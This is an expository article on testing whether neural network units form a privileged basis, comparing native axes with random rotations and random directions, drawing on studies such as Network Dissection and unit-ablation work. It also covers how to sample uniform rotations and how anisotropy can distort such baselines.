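# Random rotations and random directions as baselines for testing whether neural networks have privileged axes

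## Bases, rotations and what makes an axis privileged

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is the output of one unit, the smallest computing element of the layer. To understand a network, researchers often collect the inputs on which a single unit's output is high and look for something those inputs share, such as a dog's snout in photographs. In doing so, they assume that units are better places to look than other directions in the space of activation vectors. To test this assumption, researchers often rotate the activation vectors at random, or project them onto random directions, then repeat the analysis and compare the results with those from the original units.

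### Activation vectors and their axes

A layer with d units produces vectors of d numbers, which are points in a d-dimensional space. A basis is a set of d directions that combine in exactly one way to give each vector in the space. The native basis, in which the computer stores the layer's output, has one axis per unit, and each unit's output is the coordinate along its axis. Any other set of d perpendicular directions describes the same points equally well, with different coordinates.

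An orthogonal matrix converts a vector's coordinates in one basis of perpendicular unit vectors into its coordinates in another. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying every activation vector by Q turns all the points together rigidly about the origin, sometimes with a reflection. Here, "rotation" covers both cases.

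For example, the first unit in a two-unit layer might respond to dogs and the second to cats. The matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates a vector (a, b) by about 53 degrees to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

| Picture | Native coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Cat | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Dog and cat | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

### What a rotation keeps and what it changes

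The dog and cat vectors are √50, or about 7.1, apart in both columns, and they are at right angles in both. Multiplying by any orthogonal matrix Q preserves distances and angles. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing language models, gives the one-line proof for lengths. The squared length of Qx is xᵀQᵀQx, which equals xᵀx, the squared length of x, because QᵀQ is the identity. The dot product of any two vectors is preserved for the same reason, and so is the angle between them.

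A rotation also preserves whatever a linear classifier can extract from a layer. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. In the native basis, the weights (1, 0) detect dogs, with scores of 5, 0 and 5 on the three pictures. In the rotated basis, the weights (0.6, 0.8) give the same scores. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024), a trained classifier keeps its accuracy after a rotation if it has an intercept and an L2 penalty, a cost on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 in both bases here, but the absolute values of the weights sum to 1 in the native basis and 1.4 in the rotated one. A classifier with an L1 penalty, a cost on the sum of the absolute values, can therefore perform differently after a rotation.

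The network's output can also stay the same if the next layer undoes the rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) illustrates this with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotating the hidden vector W₁x by an orthogonal matrix O and replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals the original function.

The rotation changes how single coordinates behave. The first unit's response profile, the list of its values across inputs, was 5, 0, 5 and was easy to interpret. After the rotation, the first coordinate's values are 3, −4, −1, a mixture of dog and cat. The rotation also removes sparsity, since two of the six native values are zero and none of the rotated ones are. Neuroscientists, who call a response profile a tuning curve, face the same problem with brain recordings. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes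 that a rotation scrambles a population's tuning curves but preserves its representational similarity, the pattern of likeness between responses to different inputs. The observed axes might therefore have little to do with function. The paper also looks for conditions under which the axes are not arbitrary. The intuition it offers is that when the tuning curves differ enough from one another, every rotation makes an optimal code worse.

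Distances, angles and the accuracy of an L2-penalised classifier are the same in every rotated basis, so a statistic built only from them cannot reveal anything about the units. Testing the axes requires a statistic computed one coordinate at a time.

### The symmetry argument

Whether the axes could have any special meaning depends first on what the network does with the vector. Suppose every operation that writes the vector ends by multiplying by a matrix whose entries are all freely trainable, and every operation that reads it begins by multiplying by another such matrix. We can then multiply any invertible matrix M into all the writing matrices and its inverse into all the reading matrices. The new network computes the same function, but the vector has different coordinates. The architecture favours neither network, so there is no reason to expect a native axis to differ from any other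 direction.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model, as its example of a representation with no privileged basis. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) points out that physical quantities such as mass similarly do not depend on which end of the Earth's axis people choose to call north.

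Most layers, however, also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The best known is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A rotation applied before ReLU can destroy information that no later layer can restore. In the two-unit example, take the vectors (0, 5) and (2.4, 1.8). ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the next layer receives two different vectors. If Q is applied first, it rotates them to (−4, 3) and (0, 3), and ReLU turns both into (0, 3).

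Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of coordinates before a function σ have an equivalent after it. These are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. For ReLU, they are exactly the permutations of the units combined with positive rescaling of each unit. These are the maps that carry the positive half-axes onto one another, and the axes can be recovered from the set of them, so ReLU by itself determines where the axes lie. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), adds the case of a radial function, which multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length. This function is nonlinear, yet rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The axes are therefore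 special because a function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, and nonlinearity alone is not enough to make them so.

| Function between two weight matrices | Changes of coordinates that the next matrix can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| Radial function | Any rotation |
| Tanh | Permutations and sign flips |
| ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid | Permutations only |

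A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other axes. The order of the units is still arbitrary, and sometimes their signs or scales are too, so there is no particular reason to expect unit 17 in one trained network to match unit 17 in another.

### Convolutional layers, MLP neurons and the residual stream

A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across an image and outputs a grid of positions, with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. The activation vector here is the list of channel values at one position, and a rotation mixes the channels while leaving the grid in place. Godfrey and colleagues implement the rotation as a convolution with a filter one pixel wide. Since ReLU usually follows the filters, the channels form a privileged basis. In many networks with residual connections, which add a layer's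 input to its output, an activation function also acts on the sum, so the channels there are privileged too. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, applies no activation function to the residual output, so the argument from ReLU does not apply there.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain both kinds of space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), read from the stream and write to it through matrices.

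An MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result separately, then multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the MLP neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Gated MLPs, a common variant, also multiply two vectors entry by entry. Both of these entry-by-entry operations depend on the choice of axes, so MLP neurons have a privileged basis.

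The residual stream does not have one by this argument, even though it passes through nonlinear blocks at every layer. Ashkboos and colleagues prove this for transformers with RMSNorm, a step that divides each vector by its length. Their construction runs through the whole network:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix by Q, so that the stream starts out rotated.
2. Multiply each block's input matrix by Qᵀ. The rotation cancels, and the nonlinear function receives exactly the numbers it received before.
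3. Multiply each block's output matrix by Q, and rotate its output bias in the same way, so that the block adds a rotated result to a rotated stream.
4. Multiply the final matrix, which produces the predictions, by Qᵀ.

RMSNorm is compatible with rotations because they preserve vector lengths. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation never has to pass through the nonlinear function, because the input matrix cancels it beforehand and the output matrix restores it afterwards.

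Normalisation qualifies the result. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. That direction favours no individual axis, and one can move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations still allowed are permutations with sign flips. In five public language models, Sweeney found no pair of coordinates with equal gains at every normalisation step. Folding the gains into the adjacent weights restores full rotational freedom. "No privileged basis" therefore applies to the function a transformer computes but not to its parameters as stored, which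 do pick out axes.

Training can also make some axes privileged. By the symmetry argument, a feature should spread over the d coordinates of the residual stream, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found instead that a few coordinates carried extreme values. They suspect that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, is the cause. Even when the symmetry argument shows that an architecture leaves its axes arbitrary, we have to measure a trained network to find out whether it privileges them.

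### Privileged axes, aligned features and units with one meaning

People often conflate three claims about units: that the basis is privileged, that features are aligned with it, and that each unit has one meaning. The first is a fact about the architecture or the training. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, and axis alignment is the degree to which meaningful or recurring features lie along single axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues warn that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned", though they regard it as a minimal condition for asking whether they are.

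One reason for the gap is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Not every feature can then have its own axis. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Because the feature directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are rarely active, this interference is limited because few are active at once, and a function such as ReLU can filter out much of it.

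The same paper shows that some of the three claims can hold without the others, using a small network with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on each neuron. The researchers varied how often each feature was present, trained 1,000 networks for each setting they show, and examined the one with the lowest error. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron carried a single feature. At frequencies between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features.

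The basis was equally privileged in all these networks. When features were rarest, no neuron had a single meaning, but each feature still lay close to the axes, using only two of the five neurons, whereas a random direction would involve all five. A rotation would disturb that arrangement, so a network can do better in its native basis than in random ones even if none of its neurons has a single meaning.

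The hidden ReLU in this toy network served only to restrict the code, a weakness acknowledged in the paper. A second experiment removed this weakness by training 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, a task that needs the ReLU. Neurons again had single meanings when features were common and mixed meanings when they were rare. It is less clear how far this result carries over to full-size networks, partly because nobody knows their true features. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. The definition assumes that every feature aligns with a neuron in some larger network.

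If features are in superposition, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to search for their directions without relying on the units. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, few of which are active at a time. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder that computes how strongly the latent is active and a decoder direction that is scaled by this activity and added to the reconstruction. In a simple version, the latent activities for an activation vector x are f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and the reconstruction is W_d f + b_d, where the columns of W_d are the decoder directions. Training reduces the distance between x and its reconstruction while keeping most entries of f at zero. The symmetry argument applies here too. If one rotates every activation vector by Q, then replacing Wₑ by WₑQᵀ and rotating the decoder directions and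 b_d by Q gives the same latent activities and the same error. The dictionary therefore has no built-in tie to the layer's native axes. The latents do have a privileged basis of their own, because ReLU acts on each of them separately.

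## Stating the claim, and why two vision studies reached opposite answers

Two early studies of vision networks compared single units with random directions in the same space. They reached opposite answers, largely because they measured different things.

### The null hypothesis

Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. A score S examines the columns one at a time and returns a single number, such as a count of the columns that match a recognisable concept. Applying a rotation matrix Q to every activation vector produces a new table, XQᵀ, with one column per rotated axis. The null hypothesis is that rotation does not change the score, so S(X) = S(XQᵀ) for every Q.

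Scores vary a little from one rotation to the next even when no basis is special, so researchers test whether S(X) is consistent with being another draw from the scores of randomly rotated bases. If it is, the native-random gap, S(X) minus the mean score of those bases, should be close to zero.

A gap far larger than the spread of the random scores is a reason to reject the null hypothesis and evidence that the native axes are unusual by this score, in this layer and on these inputs. The toy networks with rare features showed that such a gap is not evidence that each unit has one meaning. A large gap also does not make the native basis the best one, because random rotations represent typical bases and a carefully chosen basis might score higher. The test does not show why the axes are unusual or whether later layers use whatever the score measures.

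A gap close to zero may mean that the axes are arbitrary, or that the score can't distinguish them from other axes. Any score built only from distances and angles has this problem, and so does a score that saturates, giving almost any axis of any basis a high mark. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the axes are arbitrary unless the same score can detect special axes where they exist.

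### Random directions judged by eye

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the practice of interpreting a unit by the images that activate it most. They searched for the images x with the largest dot product φ(x)·eᵢ, where φ(x) is the activation vector and eᵢ is the axis of unit i. They then repeated the search with a random vector v in place of eᵢ.

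They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then with AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Both times they searched images the network had not seen in training. For MNIST, they printed rows of about ten images for four units and four random directions, and described what the images in each row had in common. For example, the images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the rows of photographs also looked meaningful for both units and random directions.

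Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer. They believed the semantic information in the high layers is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. They compared this with word embeddings, where directions carry rich meanings but individual coordinates probably do not.

The evidence is thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye and gave no score. They did not report how many directions they tried, what distribution they drew them from or which layer they used. They also did not ask raters who were unaware of which rows came from units to judge them. They did acknowledge that looking at top images helps explain the network's behaviour on only part of the input distribution.

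### Counting distinct concept detectors

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues framed the question as two competing hypotheses. Under the first, interpretable concepts appear in most directions, so a rotation should change which concepts the axes match but not how many. Under the second, interpretable directions are unusual and learning converges to a special basis that aligns them with the units, so a rotation should reduce the number of matches. They treated the first hypothesis as the default, citing Szegedy and colleagues' result.

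To count matches, they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The score then takes five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record each unit's activation at every position of its output grid.
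2. For each unit, find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation grid to the resolution of the labels and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. These form the unit's active region.
4. Compare the active region with the region labelled for each concept. The overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The two pixel counts are totals over all images that have any label of the same category.
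5. Call the unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, give it the label of that best concept, and count how many different labels the layer's units have received.

Bau and colleagues call the result the number of unique detectors. Step 2 sets a separate threshold for each axis, so the score does not depend on how large an axis's values are. Each rotated axis is active over about as much of the dataset as each native unit.

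The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit's active region and a concept's labelled region each cover 1,000 pixels. An overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77 divided by 1,923 is just over 0.04. More than nine tenths of the active region can lie outside the concept, so a unit that counts as a "detector" may be far from reliable. The method also matches each axis to whichever of more than a thousand concepts fits it best, which makes some chance matches likely. The random bases show how many matches to expect without any special alignment.

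Bau and colleagues applied the score to conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of place. The layer has 256 units. They drew a random rotation Q, multiplied the activation vector at each position by it, and scored the 256 rotated axes as they had scored the units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also tried fractional rotations Q^α, which turn the axes part of the way from the native basis (α = 0) to the random one (α = 1). The count declined gradually as α rose from 0.2 to 1. The group's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection*, describes interpretability as "not isotropic in representation space", meaning that it depends on direction.

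Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives a breakdown by category for the same experiment:

| Category | Concepts matched, native basis | Concepts matched, random basis |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 32 | 5 |
| Textures | 25 | 10 |
| Scenes | 6 | 1 |
| Parts | 6 | 1 |
| Materials | 2 | 1 |
| Colours | 1 | 0 |
| All | 72 | 18 |

The total fell by 75%, slightly less than the 80% in the original paper. Objects fell by 84% but textures by only 60%, and textures make up more than half of what remains. Textures may have fallen less because close-up pictures of them differ so much from ordinary photographs that many directions separate the two. The random basis still matched 18 concepts, so without a random baseline, finding 18 detectors in a layer like this one would not be evidence that the units were special.

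The fall does not reflect a loss of information, since later layers can undo the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations without the rotation being undone first. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet, then reset and retrained the three layers after them. Accuracy was 50.3% at the start and rose to 51.9% when the new layers received the original activations and to 51.7% when they received rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well with axes that match far fewer named concepts.

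### Why the answers differ

The images with the highest values along an axis can look coherent in almost any basis. The network in the earlier example has one unit for dogs and one for cats. For photographs of a single animal, the rotation moves dogs from (5, 0) to (3, 4) and cats from (0, 5) to (−4, 3). Dogs now have the higher value on both coordinates, so the top photographs for each axis are all dogs. Both rotated axes look as coherent by eye as the original units, but the number of distinct concepts falls from two to one because cats are no longer the best match for either axis.

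Real activations vary more than this, but the same thing happens when they form well-separated clusters. An image's projection on a direction v is the projection of its cluster's centre plus some variation within the cluster. If that variation is small compared with the gaps between the projected centres, the highest projections all come from one cluster. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, about 1,000 for each digit, so a single digit can fill a row of ten. Consistent with this, several of the rows that Szegedy and colleagues printed, for both units and random directions, consist almost entirely of one digit.

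Judging axes by their top images therefore gives nearly every axis a high score, so this method could not have revealed even a large difference between the native basis and a random one. Even if random directions have coherent top images, it does not follow that units are not special.

One way the detector count avoids saturation is by using far more of each axis's activity. AlexNet's conv5 layer has a 13-by-13 output grid, and Broden has more than 60,000 images, so the top 0.5% of an axis's activations covers about 50,000 positions. A direction whose ten best images all show dogs may respond to many other things over those positions. The examples that Bau pictures in the thesis suggest that this matters, since eight native units have overlaps between 0.12 and 0.16, while six axes of the random basis have overlaps between 0.06 and 0.09.

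Second, the total counts each concept only once, so 20 axes that all match "road" add only one to it. Duplication seems to be heavier after a rotation. In the thesis's charts, the most common concept matched about nine axes in the random basis and about six units in the native one, even though the random basis had far fewer detectors overall. The 80% figure therefore combines a loss of good matches with a loss of variety, and neither the paper nor the thesis separates the two. Reporting the total number of detectors alongside the number of different concepts would separate them.

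In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues linked the two methods directly. For each of five concepts, they found the best single unit and the best axis of a randomly rotated basis, then compared their top images and overlap scores. The single unit was better on both counts for most concepts. For heads, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. Someone judging by eye would have called this axis as good a head detector as the unit.

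The studies may also disagree because they tested different layers. Szegedy and colleagues did not name theirs, and alignment may vary from layer to layer. Different training images are a less likely explanation, because the journal version also found a fall in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection that Szegedy and colleagues used.

### How far the inference holds

Bau and colleagues describe only one rotation and do not mention repeating it. The code released by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) uses one random seed to generate all the fractional powers of a rotation, and the plotting script lists one run for each of the five powers. The gradual decline therefore probably traces one path, from the native basis to one random basis, and its five points are not independent. But a single rotation supplies 256 random directions, so the count depends less on chance than a result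 from a single direction would.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The detector count fell in both, and it fell further in the network trained on places, which they attribute to that network having more detectors to begin with. An unlucky rotation could not plausibly explain a fall this large over ten repeats.

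The papers do not specify whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU that follows the convolution in conv5. The released code multiplies the stored conv5 values by the rotation and applies no nonlinear function afterwards. But it reads the network's definition from a separate file, so the code alone does not show whether the stored values had already passed through the ReLU.

For the native units, it makes little difference whether activations are measured before or after the ReLU, because a unit with a threshold above zero has nearly the same active region either way. A rotated axis, however, is a weighted sum of the values of all 256 units, and these include negative values only if the rotation is applied before the ReLU. The order could therefore affect the random basis's score, and with it the size of the fall.

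The cut-off of 0.04 is also arbitrary. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the order of the networks stable. They give no corresponding figures for a basis and its rotation. The examples in the thesis suggest that a stricter cut-off would widen the relative gap between the two, since all of the pictured native units reach an overlap of 0.10 and none of the pictured random axes do. A much looser cut-off would turn nearly every axis in both bases into a detector, so the bases would differ only in the variety of their labels.

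The list of concepts also limits the experiment. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even if that concept is clear to a person. The same is true of a rotated axis. Every Broden concept corresponds to an English word, so the experiment shows that the native axes match more *named* concepts than random axes do. Random directions could have consistent meanings that no common word describes, and the score would miss them. Some concepts also cannot be matched in any basis. Each axis is active over about 0.5% of the dataset, so a colour that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels cannot get an overlap above 0.04, even if the active region lies entirely inside it.

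Human ratings suggest how much the list leaves out. Bau and colleagues showed people the top image patches of units from an AlexNet trained on places, with a proposed description. The raters confirmed human-written interpretations for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For these units, they found the automatic labels descriptive 71% of the time, against 91% for the human-written ones. In the first convolutional layer, they found the automatic labels descriptive only 37% of the time, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The raters saw only native units. If they had also judged rotated axes, without being told which were which, the study would have repeated the test of Szegedy and colleagues with proper controls.

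Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed both the list of concepts and the cut-offs in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used a separate vision model to label the images with 1,825 concepts, and counted the top 1% of activations as active. In the 512-unit last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network, they found detectors for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. They did not report a rotated baseline for these numbers in the main text. Since 18 of the 72 matches in AlexNet had a counterpart in the random basis, it is hard to know how many of the 93 in VGG-16 reflect special axes.

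Even if we accept the 80% fall in full, it rules out only the first of the two hypotheses. The second also claims that learning is responsible for the alignment and that the units are a meaningful decomposition of what the network has learned. Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. But an untrained network may lack these concepts in every basis, so the appearance of detectors does not show when the concepts became aligned with the units.

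Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, provides better evidence that alignment depends on training conditions. Accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it, but the network had substantially fewer unique detectors with it. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily while it learns, but they did not test this.

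The experiment also doesn't show that units are the best directions for finding concepts. The "best" rotated axis in the journal version is the best of those a random rotation produced, and nobody optimised it to match the concept. Bau and colleagues cite earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units. The experiment gives good support to the narrower claim in Bau's thesis. There, Bau presents the result as evidence against a dense distributed code, in which any arbitrary combination of units would pick out a meaningful concept, and adds that single units match human concepts imperfectly, but much better than arbitrary combinations do.

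### Removing units and removing random directions

A different score doesn't use the concept list. If units are special to the network itself, removing one should do a different kind of damage from removing a random direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018) tested this on AlexNet's conv5 and on the last block of ResNet18, a newer convolutional network with residual connections.

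They first removed single units by setting their weights and biases to zero, then measured how accuracy changed on images the network had not seen in training. One unit in the AlexNet trained on places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points.

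To remove a random direction, they rotated the activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space has a weight of roughly 1/16 on each unit, so removing it changes many units slightly without setting any of them to zero.

Zhou and colleagues removed each unit and each random direction and recorded the largest resulting drop in accuracy for any single class. This number tends to be positive even when the removal does no real harm, because the accuracy of some class out of hundreds will usually drop by chance. The random directions show how large such drops are without special axes. In both networks, removing units caused larger drops than removing random directions, so the null hypothesis fails by this measure too. The measure still depends on categories that people chose, but the network was trained to recognise those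 categories, and the result reflects what later layers do with the unit.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the effects on overall accuracy. Removing units again had a larger effect than removing random directions, but the difference was so small that they magnified the graph's scale a thousand times to make it visible. The native axes therefore look barely special on this score, although they looked clearly special on the other score with the same networks and removals.

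## Drawing the random rotations and directions

The native-random gap depends on both the network and how researchers draw the random bases. They usually draw from the Haar measure, the uniform distribution over rotations. Its defining property is that if Q follows the Haar measure and U is any fixed orthogonal matrix, then UQ and QU follow it too. The distribution therefore does not favor the native axes over any other basis.

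### A uniform rotation in four steps

Filling a matrix with random numbers does not make it orthogonal, so drawing a random rotation takes the steps below. *What Is a Random Orthogonal Matrix?* (Higham, 2020) gives two lines of code for the first three steps. Step 4 excludes reflections.

1. Fill an n-by-n matrix Z with independent numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Compute the QR decomposition Z = QR, in which Q is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
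3. Wherever a diagonal entry of R is negative, reverse the sign of the matching column of Q.
4. Compute the determinant of Q, which is 1 for a pure rotation and −1 if there is a reflection. If it is −1, reverse the sign of one column.

The method works because the probability density of a Gaussian matrix Z depends only on the sum of its squared entries, which doesn't change when Z is multiplied by a fixed rotation U. UZ therefore has the same distribution as Z. If Z decomposes into QR with positive numbers on the diagonal of R, then UZ decomposes into (UQ)R. So UQ has the same distribution as Q, and this property defines the Haar measure.

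Step 3 is easy to leave out. The QR decomposition is not unique, since flipping the signs of a column of Q and the matching row of R gives the same product. Standard software chooses the signs for numerical accuracy, based on the entries of Z. With the usual rule, the top-left entry of Q is always negative, although under the Haar measure it should be positive half the time.

In *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, Mezzadri demonstrates the error on unitary matrices, the complex-number counterparts of orthogonal ones. The eigenvalues of a unitary matrix lie on a circle, and under the Haar measure their average density is uniform around it. Mezzadri generated 10,000 matrices of size 50 by 50 without the sign correction and found a clearly uneven density, whereas the density with the correction matched the theory.

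The effect of this error depends on the score and on whether the columns or rows of Q serve as the new axes. If the columns serve as the axes, the error only reverses some of them, which can change a score based on an axis's highest values but not one that ignores signs, such as an absolute correlation. If the rows serve as the axes, as they do when Q multiplies an activation vector from the left, the error alters the weights within each axis. Ready-made routines avoid the problem. For example, a function in the Python library SciPy returns Haar-distributed rotations with determinant 1. Stewart's faster method from 1980 multiplies n − 1 simple reflections together. NAG's library routine *G05PXF* is based on this method, and its documentation also includes a sign correction.

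### A whole basis or separate directions

To draw a single random direction, it is enough to fill a vector with Gaussian numbers and divide it by its length. Each column of a Haar-distributed matrix, taken alone, has the same distribution. But the columns of a rotation are exactly perpendicular to one another, whereas the cosine between two independently drawn directions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

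This standard deviation is small in a large layer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on why language models decline to answer, compares its direction of interest with an independently drawn one in Qwen3-4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0198 for the cosine, and the paper reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02.

Although the overlaps between n independent directions are small, they add up, and the set is not even approximately a rotation. Projecting activations onto all of the directions stretches some parts of the space up to about twofold and almost erases others. Researchers need a true rotation when the score concerns a whole basis, such as a count of distinct concepts, or when a later layer has to undo the change. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied one to the 64 filters of AlexNet's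 first layer. Independent draws are enough if the score concerns one direction at a time.

### Turning the axes part of the way

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) computes a fractional rotation Q^α using the Schur decomposition, Q = WTWᵀ. The columns of the orthogonal matrix W define new axes, grouped in pairs, and T rotates the plane of each pair separately through an angle θ between −π and π. Replacing every θ with αθ gives T^α, and Q^α = WT^αWᵀ. De Varda and colleagues drew ten rotations for each comparison and evaluated each rotation at 11 values of α.

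Reflections have to be excluded here because no continuous series of rotations leads from the native basis to a reflected one. An orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 reverses an axis that cannot be paired with another to form a plane of rotation.

We can work out how far a given α moves the axes. The cosine between axis i and its rotated copy is the i-th diagonal entry of Q^α, so the mean cosine is the sum of the diagonal entries divided by n. That sum is the same in every basis. In the axes given by W, each plane contributes 2 cos(αθ) to it, which makes the mean cosine equal to the average of cos(αθ) over the planes. When n is large, the angles of a uniform rotation fill the range from −π to π evenly, as in Mezzadri's flat density. The average is then

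(1/2π) ∫ cos(αθ) dθ = sin(πα)/(πα),

where the integral runs from −π to π.

| α | Mean cosine with the original axis | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 21° |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 41° |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 76° |
| 1 | 0 | 90° |

At α = 0.2, the smallest power that *Network Dissection* used, a typical axis keeps about 88% of its squared length on its original unit, so it is unsurprising that many of the concept detectors survived. Any score that responds smoothly to the orientation of the axes will change gradually with α, so the scores at intermediate values add little to the comparison between α = 0 and α = 1. Only the basis at α = 1 is a draw from the null distribution. The intermediate bases all stay close to the native one, and their distance from it follows the formula only if the sign correction has made the angles uniform.

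### When one direction holds most of the variance

A random baseline can be misleading even when rotations are drawn uniformly, because activations are usually anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others.

Suppose one principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, holds 90% of the variance, and many other directions share the remaining 10%. A random unit vector has a coordinate of about g/√n along the dominant component, where g is a standard Gaussian number. It picks up 0.9g²/n of the total variance from that component and about 0.1/n from all the others together. The dominant component's share of the variance along the random direction is therefore

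0.9g² / (0.9g² + 0.1).

The median of g² is about 0.45, so the median random direction gets about 80% of its variance from this one component. The number of dimensions cancels out, so the result is the same for any large layer. About three quarters of random directions get more than half of their variance from the component. If two rotated axes each get 80% from it, their values have a correlation of about 0.8 or −0.8, and the random basis consists largely of noisy copies of a single signal.

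In the native basis, the dominant component may be concentrated in a few units. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream in transformers. If one unit carries the whole dominant component, the other units can respond to many different things, while most rotated axes repeat that one unit's signal. A count of distinct concepts would then fall sharply after the rotation, even if the other units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of one another. The native axes would be unusual, but only because of one unit.

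If the dominant component is instead spread over all the units, the native axes are also near copies of one another. De Varda and colleagues found this in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where it distorted comparisons that used the sign of a correlation.

A few inputs can also produce the anisotropy. In most of the models that de Varda and colleagues studied, some tokens (words or word fragments) had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. These were typically the first token of a sentence and a final punctuation mark or special token. Including them inflated the results, so the researchers excluded them before averaging the activations over each sentence.

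### Corrections and the hypotheses they test

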